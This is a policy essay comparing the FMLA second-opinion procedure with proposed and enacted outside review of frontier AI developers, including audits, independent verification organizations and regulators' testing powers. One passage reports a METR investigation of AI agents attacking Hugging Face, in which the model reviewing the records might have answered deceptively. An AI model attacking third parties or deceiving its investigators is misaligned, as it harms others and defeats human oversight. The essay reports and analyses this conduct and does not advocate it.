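| 60% | 84% | 36% |
| 70% | 91% | 49% |
| 80% | 96% | 64% |
| 90% | 99% | 81% |

With doctors who are right 70% of the time, the procedure protects nine in ten workers with good claims but stops only half the bad ones. At Honda's price of $700 per opinion, the employer would spend about $2,400 for each bad claim it stopped, even if it challenged only bad claims. Real doctors also make some of the same mistakes, since they may read the same records and hear the same account from the patient. When they do, extra opinions help less than the table suggests.

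The third opinion ends the medical dispute, which is useful even when that opinion is wrong. But the procedure doesn't ensure that the third doctor is better than the other two. Researchers could test its accuracy by having a panel of specialists assess workers who have already had all three opinions, without telling the panel the results. For intermittent leave, they could also compare each doctor's forecast with the flare-ups that followed, using symptom diaries or treatment records. Attendance records alone would not be enough, because workers may take as many days as their certification allows.

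### Whether the employer's doctor favors the employer

The calculation also assumes that no doctor favors either side. But the first doctor may have treated the worker for years, and the second may hope for more work from the employer. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much FMLA doctors favor either side.

A high rate of unfavorable second opinions would not prove bias, because employers order them when they doubt the certification. Even a fair doctor should therefore reject more of these claims than average. But if FNG Human Resources was right that doctors dislike contradicting colleagues, some doctors will support the worker's claim out of professional courtesy.

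The best way to separate bias from the choice of cases is to give different experts the same file and vary only who they think hired them. Murrie and colleagues did this with more than 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to rate offenders as more dangerous than those who believed they were working for the defense. This is strong evidence that being hired by one side can change a clinical judgment. The effect on FMLA doctors could be smaller, though, because criminal cases are more openly adversarial than leave examinations.

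The jointly chosen third doctor limits the harm a biased second doctor can do. Suppose doctors are right 70% of the time, except that the second always sides with the employer. Every dispute then goes to the third doctor, and a justified leave survives 70% of the time, compared with 91% if the second doctor were unbiased. This is a serious loss for workers, but they still do far better than if the employer's doctor decided. The third doctor protects workers only if they take part, and the Chicago bus operator did not.

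Companies that run leave programs for employers could probably report how often the third doctor agrees with the first and how often with the second. If third doctors nearly always overruled the second doctor, whom the employer chooses, that would suggest bias but wouldn't prove it, because third doctors see only disputed cases. An experiment like Murrie's, using FMLA files and telling some doctors that the worker was paying, would be more convincing.

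### Whether a rarely used right deters weak claims

Defenders of the procedure can argue that the number of second opinions doesn't show its full effect. Workers who know that the employer can require an independent examination may not submit weak certifications, and their doctors may be more careful. If the procedure deters weak certifications in this way, employers will seldom need to use it.

Reported misuse of leave is low, which is consistent with this argument. CEPR (2013), a Washington think tank, reports that in a 2012 survey, 1.6% of worksites had confirmed any misuse of FMLA leave and 2.5% suspected it from patterns of absence or other circumstantial evidence. But the figures would also be low if few workers were inclined to cheat, or if employers rarely caught those who did. Many workers may also never have heard of second opinions, so the possibility of one could not have deterred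 them.

Leave administrators could use the certification forms they have to test whether the threat of a second opinion restrains doctors. Employers cannot require a second opinion on a recertification, but they can again when the next leave year begins. If the threat restrains doctors, their estimates of how much leave a patient needs should rise in recertifications and fall again at the start of the new leave year. A worsening illness could explain the rise but would not usually explain the fall.

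The Chicago case suggests a smaller test. If routine second opinions on the chiropractor's forms deterred weak claims, he should have certified fewer of the transit authority's employees after ReedGroup began requiring second opinions. Researchers would also need to check whether those employees stopped asking for leave or went to another provider.

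## What laws and agreements require of AI developers

The FMLA lets an employer get a second opinion on a medical certification, but no American statute gives a government or the public the right to have someone else test an AI developer's safety claims. An Illinois law will require outside audits of the largest developers starting in 2028, but the audits will check whether a company follows the rules, not whether its model is dangerous. Three proposals in Congress would go further. For now, outside review in the United States depends mostly on promises that developers can withdraw. European Union law already lets the regulator test a model itself.

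### The Illinois audit

Most existing laws on frontier AI require developers to publish a document, usually called a safety framework, that explains how they manage the gravest risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around such frameworks. California was the first state to require them, with a 2025 law called SB 53, and New York followed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. Neither California nor New York requires developers to hire an outside auditor.

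Illinois has enacted an audit requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a note by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues from the law firm Skadden, the Act largely tracks the California and New York laws apart from the audit, and the state enacted it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and to hire an auditor start a year later.

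The audit applies to "large frontier developers". A developer qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Neither threshold measures what the model can do, so a developer that built an equally capable model with less computation would not be audited.

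The framework must cover ten topics, all concerned with catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Among other things, the developer must describe its thresholds for recognizing dangerous capabilities, the protections it applies, how it secures the model against theft and how it manages risks from using the model internally.

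Each year, the developer must retain a third party to audit its compliance. This duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify in 2029, and its duty would begin 90 days later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The developer must publish the results within 30 days of receiving the report, but if the auditor takes most of a year to write it, the public may not see the first results until late 2028 or later.

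The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. Illinois does not license or register these auditors, so the developer is the first to judge who is competent. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

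The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises, forbidding copying, or restricting note-taking.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation and recommend improvements. It must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. It must also list the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the methods they used and the information they reviewed. The lead auditor must sign the report.

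The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. If the two offices ask for the report, they also get a redacted version. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the drafters may have expected the state to obtain one some other way. The developer must keep the full report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

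### Why it is not a second opinion

The Illinois auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which covers the framework, the developer's public reports and its statements about risk. The developer writes the promises in its framework, designs the tests and sets the passing mark. The Act does not require the auditor, or anyone else outside the company, to test the model. Under the FMLA, the nearest equivalent to such an audit would be an employer calling the doctor's office to authenticate a form, not sending the worker to another doctor.

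An audit could still lead to such a test if the developer has promised one. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its protections. If a developer promises an outside test of every major model and then skips one, it has broken its own framework, and the state can fine it. But the developer decides how much to promise, and the risk of a fine gives it a reason to promise less.

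The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor might want to test a model before accepting a safety claim. But the ban exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An auditor could therefore stop after finding that the developer had reasonable grounds for its claim, even if a better test would have shown the claim to be wrong. It is also unclear whether the "materials" that the auditor may see include the model.

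An unfavorable audit report has few direct consequences. The Act does not require the developer to withdraw a model or delay the next one. Because audits are annual, a model may have been on sale for months before an auditor reviews its records. Under the FMLA, by contrast, a worker can lose the leave's protection after an unfavorable second opinion, unless a third doctor disagrees with it.

Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company that barely meets the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Violations include failing to have the audit done, making a forbidden statement and failing to follow the framework. The Act gives members of the public no right to sue over violations.

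Even so, the audit may be worth having. A company has a reason to keep good test records if it knows an outsider will read them. The published report would show whether the company ran the tests it promised, which would answer one complaint about system cards, but it wouldn't show whether a different tester would have got a different answer.

### The European regulator's power to test

The European Union's AI Act imposes stricter duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It does not require the testers to come from outside the company.

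Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission may do this when the documents it has requested are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026.

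Article 92 of the EU AI Act comes closest to the FMLA second opinion of the laws now in force. The party with the doubt, here the Commission, decides whether to order a test and chooses the tester, who examines the model instead of the paperwork. But there is no equivalent of the third opinion, so a provider that disagrees with the result has to argue with the Commission and, eventually, in court.

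### The FRONTIER Act in its July version

The FRONTIER Act was the first of the current proposals in Congress to combine an audit with a deeper outside assessment. Three House members from each party introduced it on July 23, 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill, H.R. 9925, divided developers into three tiers, and each tier had to meet the duties of the tiers below it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the thresholds for the tiers, with dollar amounts measured over the preceding 36 months.

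| Tier | Who is in it | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | None, though it must publish reports on its models and report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Annual compliance audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Annual compliance audit and continuing assessment by an IVO |

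The federal bill's revenue threshold for an audit is a tenth of Illinois's, and the bill counts three years of revenue where Illinois counts one. A young company that had raised billions from investors but sold little could therefore face a federal audit while falling outside the Illinois law. The two audits are otherwise similar. Both check whether the developer complied with its framework and other duties, and both end in a published report with redactions. The federal framework would also have to meet minimum requirements set by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, so the company would have less freedom to write a lenient one.

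The more ambitious layer applies only to very large developers. Each would have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the Under Secretary licenses and oversees. Besides checking whether the company had kept its promises, the IVO would continually assess whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and protections reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. It could see unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time, and it would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce.

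The summary defines an acceptable level as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Weighing the two is a strange task for a technical reviewer. Suppose a model greatly speeds up the search for new drugs but slightly raises the chance of an engineered epidemic. Two IVOs could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the benefits justified the risk. Under the FMLA, the second doctor only has to say whether the worker can do the job, not whether the leave is worth the burden on the employer, and doctors find it hard to agree even on the worker's ability.

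The bill's summary doesn't require an IVO to test the model, but it does let an IVO subcontract specialized portions of an assessment, for example by hiring a biosecurity laboratory to run experiments. Supporters seem to expect testing. Fathom praised the bill for not writing a single testing method into the statute, for letting competing IVOs improve their methods, and for letting the government revoke the license of an IVO whose work proves unreliable. The summary would not clearly prevent an IVO from relying entirely on the developer's own results, though an IVO that did so would struggle to defend its conclusions.

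The proposed penalties were much larger than those in Illinois. A developer that failed to get its audit or retain an IVO could have faced a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas Illinois caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million in total.

The July version would also have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning audits, independent verification, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary lists the Illinois Act among the laws this clause targeted. If the bill had passed at once, Congress would have overridden the only state audit requirement for frontier developers less than three weeks after the governor signed the Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists avoiding "a patchwork of state regulations" among the bill's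 purposes.

### Trahan's revision

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that the new version still relies on IVOs but no longer overrides stronger state laws. If the revised bill passed, a developer could face the Illinois audit as well as federal duties.

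Illinois's Act can limit the duplication by letting a developer meet a federal standard instead of the state's requirements, once the state has designated that standard as suitable. To qualify, the federal standard must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. An annual federal audit on the July model might well meet that condition.

The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three current proposals. It therefore leaves much to the IVOs' judgment. Two IVOs might reasonably demand different protections for similar models, which would give a developer a reason to look for the more lenient one.

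The bill also seems to have lost its Republican co-leader because of the change, at least for now. Representative Jay Obernolte of California led the July version with Trahan but has not formally joined the revision, though Trahan has said they are still talking. The original appealed to Republicans partly because its national rules replaced state ones, so regaining bipartisan support may require a compromise on the clause that protects the Illinois audit.

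### MONITOR and SAFE AI

Two other proposals would have the federal government decide whether a developer may release a model. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors are Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican.

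Under MONITOR, a developer would need government approval before releasing an advanced model, and IVOs would do the reviewing. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing system and say it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, the bill would change less in practice than it seems to, though a later administration would find a statute harder to abandon than an informal practice.

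An FMLA second opinion requires a reason for doubt, but MONITOR's approval requirement would cover every model in its scope, even those nobody has reason to suspect. In this respect it is more like the approval of a new aircraft than the review of a medical form.

SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside AI companies, rather than rely on private reviewers, to test models before the companies deployed them publicly or internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Testing before internal use is important because a developer's staff may use a powerful model for months before customers get it.

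The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. That liability might partly substitute for a reviewer, since a company that has to pay for damage has its own reason to look for dangers.

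A government that used its own employees to evaluate models would be like an employer sending a worker to its staff doctor. The FMLA forbids this for a second opinion, although disability law permits it. The objection to a company doctor is that the employer saves money when the doctor denies the leave. A government evaluator has no such direct financial interest in blocking a model, but political superiors may still press for a particular answer. Using government employees also means the state would not have to find a qualified private tester whose other income doesn't come from the industry.

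The sponsors present the draft as bringing in outside scrutiny without taking power from the states. In her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Beyer said on November 19 that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so details may change before they introduce a bill.

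Hashim and colleagues rank SAFE AI as the strongest of the three proposals, based on the powers the draft would create rather than evidence that they would work. Hashim openly welcomes tougher regulation. The article identifies delay as the draft's main weakness. The Secretary of Commerce would receive emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the draft in March 2027, government testing might not begin until September 2028, after the Illinois audit requirement had taken effect.

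Even that date is optimistic, because the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. The sponsors of FRONTIER and MONITOR would have to reintroduce them, and the sponsors of SAFE AI would have to turn their draft into a bill. Democrats will control the new Congress, which may help proposals whose sponsors are nearly all Democrats, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

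### Other proposals in the states

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, unlike the duty Illinois imposes, but developers that obtained it would have gained some protection from lawsuits over harm caused by their models. A developer confident of winning those lawsuits without certification would have had little reason to apply.

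AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required auditors to enroll with a state agency, follow rules on independence and face public reports of misconduct. It would have covered people carrying out audits required by other laws, but would not itself have required any developer to undergo one. Illinois has no such register, so the two states' approaches would complement each other well. California legislators introduced both bills in a session that ended on November 30, 2026, and any bill that had not become law by then would have to be reintroduced.

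Lawmakers in Virginia (HB 797) and in the Massachusetts Senate have also considered independent review of AI. None of these efforts had led to mandatory audits of frontier developers by July 2026, when Levi and colleagues described the Illinois requirement as the first in any state.

### The White House accord

The nearest deadline comes from a voluntary accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the White House on September 29, 2026. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies made four commitments, which at first had no dates.

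The dates came on December 3, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to establish minimum internal standards for those controls. It also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

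If the companies keep to the timetable, all six will have an auditor a full year before Illinois requires one. But Stan points out that the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because each company is due to hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the minimum standards the auditor would check it against.

The accord also leaves unclear what the auditors must do. The White House's reference to monitoring "model safety" could mean testing models, but the surrounding commitments concern controls, standards and board review, which are the usual subjects of a compliance audit. A company could keep its promise by the December deadline either by hiring an accounting firm to review its procedures or by hiring specialists to attack its newest model.

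No one can enforce the promise, either. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news outlet Semafor describing the accord as "nonbinding". A company that missed the deadline would risk embarrassing itself and displeasing an administration it may want contracts from. Those risks may be strong incentives, but only while the White House is paying attention. The Illinois duty, by contrast, will recur every year unless legislators repeal it or federal law displaces it.

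### The European code of practice

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is also voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are binding whether or not a company signs the code. A company that signs can use the code to show that it meets those duties, while one that doesn't must show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

The code goes further than Article 55 on outside testing. Signatories promise that qualified independent evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, will test models with systemic risk. The tests must address the main systemic risks, which include loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. An evaluator needs expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security. Neither the Illinois Act nor the White House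 accord clearly provides for such a second test.

One of the two exceptions lets a signatory skip the outside test if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the code's full process. This saves effort on minor updates, but the developer makes the comparison. If it wrongly concludes that a new model is no more dangerous, it could skip the test that would have exposed the mistake.

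A signatory can also go ahead if it has looked early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The FMLA's exception for rural areas is narrower, because the worker still sees a second doctor, even if it is one the employer regularly uses, whereas a shortage of evaluators under the code can mean no second test. Few organizations can rigorously assess frontier models, so the code's exception could matter a good deal.

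### The measures by type of review

The table sorts the main measures by the kind of review each one comes closest to. The FRONTIER Act appears twice because its July version contains two separate reviews.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Type of review | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Compliance audit | Auditor retained by the developer |
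| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Bill (July version) | Compliance audit | Independent auditor |
| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by December 31 | Probably a compliance audit | External auditor hired by the developer |
| FRONTIER Act, continuing assessment | Bill; revision keeps IVOs | Independent assessment that may include a model test | Licensed IVO |
| MONITOR Act | Bill introduced December 3 | Independent model test before government approval | IVO |
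| EU code of practice | Voluntary; in use since 2025 | Independent model test, with exceptions | Qualified outside evaluator |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Government test | European Commission or experts it appoints |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government test | Government evaluators inside the company |

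## Who pays the reviewer and who chooses it

Under the FMLA, an employer that doubts a certification pays for the second opinion and chooses the doctor. In most AI review schemes, the developer whose claim is in doubt pays the reviewer and chooses it.

| Review | Who pays | Who chooses the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| FMLA first certification | Worker (claimant) | Worker (claimant) |
| FMLA second opinion | Employer (doubter) | Employer (doubter) |
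| FMLA third opinion | Employer (doubter) | Worker and employer jointly |
| Illinois audit | Developer (claimant) | Developer (claimant) |
| White House accord | Developer (claimant) | Developer (claimant) |
| FRONTIER Act assessment | Developer (claimant) | Developer (claimant), from licensed IVOs |

In this respect, the Illinois audit resembles a worker's first certification, because the party making the claim hires the professional who vouches for it.

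The employer pays for the third opinion, but the worker has an equal say in choosing the doctor. One party can therefore pay for a review without having sole control over who does it. Sharing the choice of reviewer matters more in AI, where the developer can best afford a review and has the most to gain from picking a lenient reviewer.

### What paying does to a doubter

Suppose an examination costs an employer $1,000 and a successful challenge saves it $5,000 in overtime and temporary staff. The employer saves money on average only if its chance of success is above 20%. An employer that thinks it has a 10% chance will let the leave go ahead, even if it has real doubts.

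The threshold is higher if the employer also has to pay for a third opinion. Say that opinion costs another $1,000 and favors the employer half the time. The employer then breaks even only if the second doctor has a two-in-three chance of rejecting the certification, which makes the overall chance of success one in three.

These costs are useful because they discourage employers from sending every worker on leave to another doctor. The employer that pays them also gains if the challenge succeeds, so it has a reason to pay for checks that are worth the money to it.

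This works badly when the benefit of a check is spread over the public. For example, a $1 million evaluation might find a flaw in a new model that would otherwise cause $10 billion of damage, divided equally among 100 million people. The table shows how likely the evaluation must be to find the flaw, and so prevent the damage, for it to be worth buying.

| Who would pay | Loss avoided | Chance at which the evaluation pays for itself |
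|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | $10 billion | 0.01% |
| A bank that would bear 1% of the damage | $100 million | 1% |
| One member of the public | $100 | Never |

If the real chance is 0.5%, the evaluation is worth $50 million to the public as a whole, but neither the bank nor any individual would buy it. Each would also rather someone else paid, because a warning protects even people who didn't pay for it.

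A government can pay on everyone's behalf, but the agency that orders the evaluation pays from its own budget and earns nothing from the damage it prevents. An agency with $20 million a year could buy only twenty of these evaluations, even if fifty were worthwhile. A rule that whoever doubts an AI safety claim must pay to check it would therefore probably produce too little checking.

Making the developer pay removes that obstacle, but a rival or a campaign group that could order evaluations at the developer's expense might demand one for every minor update. The rules on what starts a review would then have to limit unnecessary requests, as cost does under the FMLA.

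### What paying does to the reviewer

A developer that chooses its reviewer can exploit honest disagreement. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and each qualified evaluator has a 30% chance of missing the danger, independently of the others. An evaluator drawn at random would wrongly clear the model 30% of the time. A developer that could sound out five evaluators and hire the most favorable would get the model cleared 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Over time, the more lenient evaluators would also get more of the work.

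An employer can shop for a second doctor in the same way, though the third opinion limits the harm.

AI evaluators depend on developers for access as well as money. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters report, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies "to let us back in". Her account is second-hand, and she was promoting laws on the subject. But even an evaluator that charged nothing would have this incentive, since it couldn't test the next model if the developer shut it out.

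In 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR relied heavily on OpenAI to investigate an attack by OpenAI's own agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the work used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that its answers were deliberately false.

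Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. OpenAI's free credits evidently didn't stop him from criticizing it frankly. But METR could not have counted on getting the credits, and an evaluator working with a less cooperative developer might have had to do a much smaller investigation.

### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on who should hire a reviewer comes from pollution control in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative with the regulator's help.

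The existing system had safeguards against bad audits. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 ($800). At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

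The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and ran for two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning the plant.
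- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The pattern was clearest for particulates, a form of air pollution that includes soot and dust. Auditors reported 73% of plants just under the limit, but in the repeat measurements only 19% were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

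The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one. This is strong evidence that the auditors' incentives mattered, and that the improvement didn't come just from recruiting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping their readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The evidence is therefore stronger for more truthful reports than for cleaner plants. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put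 the costs of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution did jump when auditors began to receive bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. If the fee didn't cover the cost of an audit, even a randomly assigned auditor would have a reason to skip measurements. A law that adopted only one of the changes might achieve much less.

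The result may not apply to AI for two other reasons. The central pool held money raised for the study, so the experiment didn't test whether companies that paid into a pool would gain influence over it. Also, the engineers could repeat a pollution reading with the same equipment, while two AI evaluators may get different results because one is better at elicitation.

Credit rating resembles AI evaluation more closely, because the reviewer judges a future risk. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. This fits the theory that agencies rate valuable customers leniently, though those customers may differ from other companies in ways that affect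 their ratings.

A rating agency that charged investors was like the employer's doctor, since it was paid by the party with doubts about the claim. But investors pay for a rating partly to learn something other investors don't know. A warning about a dangerous model does the most good when everyone hears it, so an evaluator would struggle to support itself by selling such warnings to subscribers.

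### Limits on financial ties

A law can let the developer choose the reviewer but forbid the worst conflicts of interest, as Illinois does by banning financial interests and result-based fees.

Koivula and Tlaie identify ties that such a ban can miss. An assessor may get most of its income from one developer, or its staff may hope to work there later. Staff who used to work for a developer may still own shares they can't yet sell. Consulting work is another kind of tie. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it and, in Koivula and Tlaie's account, ignored signs of fraud to keep a valuable client.

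Even an auditor with none of these ties may want the developer to hire it again next year. Koivula and Tlaie would therefore require a developer to change assessors after a set period, as the United Kingdom does for the auditors of listed companies. But Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit, and the reports were still unreliable. Plants chose each new auditor themselves, so a lenient firm that lost one client could pick up another. Rotation would probably work better if someone else chose the replacement.

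*Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* suggests that auditors be nonprofits funded by companies, governments and donors, with no single funder essential and no company seats on their boards. An auditor funded this way could survive losing a developer's fee, but it would still need the developer's permission to test the model.

### Licensed verifiers and the referee objection

Another remedy is for the government to license the reviewers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to safety standards. Fathom has turned a related proposal by Dean Ball into model legislation.

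The argument for licensing is that legislators understand frontier models less well than developers do, and any detailed rules they write may soon be out of date. Under licensing, the government would set the safety outcome and leave the methods to IVOs, which would compete to develop better ones. Fathom says it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers, so it doesn't have the most obvious conflict of interest in recommending that developers hire IVOs.

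California has already adopted part of this approach. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating IVOs, and the state must certify them by January 1, 2028, according to The Next Web. AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a covered audit, an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. That definition seems to describe a compliance audit more than a test of a model.

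Gabriel Weil, a law professor and senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, makes the main objection to independent verification organizations (IVOs) in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). He argues that IVOs would compete by being lenient, because the developers they judge would also choose and pay them. He compares them to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were under pressure to approve the securities of the issuers that hired them.

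Weil thinks the problem is worse if a certificate also protects the developer from lawsuits. The developer would then have a reason to do whatever earned the certificate and little reason to reduce other risks. Connecticut's pilot program offers weaker protection. The state can approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court without making it immune. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

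Supporters of IVOs reply that an overly lenient IVO would lose its license. Weil answers that a government able to judge the verifiers' technical work would have much less need for them. But a government could check a sample of evaluations with far fewer experts than it would need to do them all, just as the engineers in Gujarat repeated only a fifth of the readings.

But the evidence from Gujarat also supports part of Weil's objection. Auditors there already held certificates that the regulator could withdraw, but false reports were still common. A regulator can't punish bad work it never discovers, so a licensing law for AI would need a budget for repeating evaluations. It would also need enough licensed IVOs that others could take over if the regulator closed one.

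The government could also license IVOs and assign them to developers. This would keep the private expertise that Hadfield and Fathom want but end competition for customers. IVOs would have to compete for something else, such as accuracy bonuses like those used in Gujarat. Supporters who value competition because it improves testing methods might accept this, but those who want developers to choose their own IVOs probably wouldn't.

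### A common fund and public assignment

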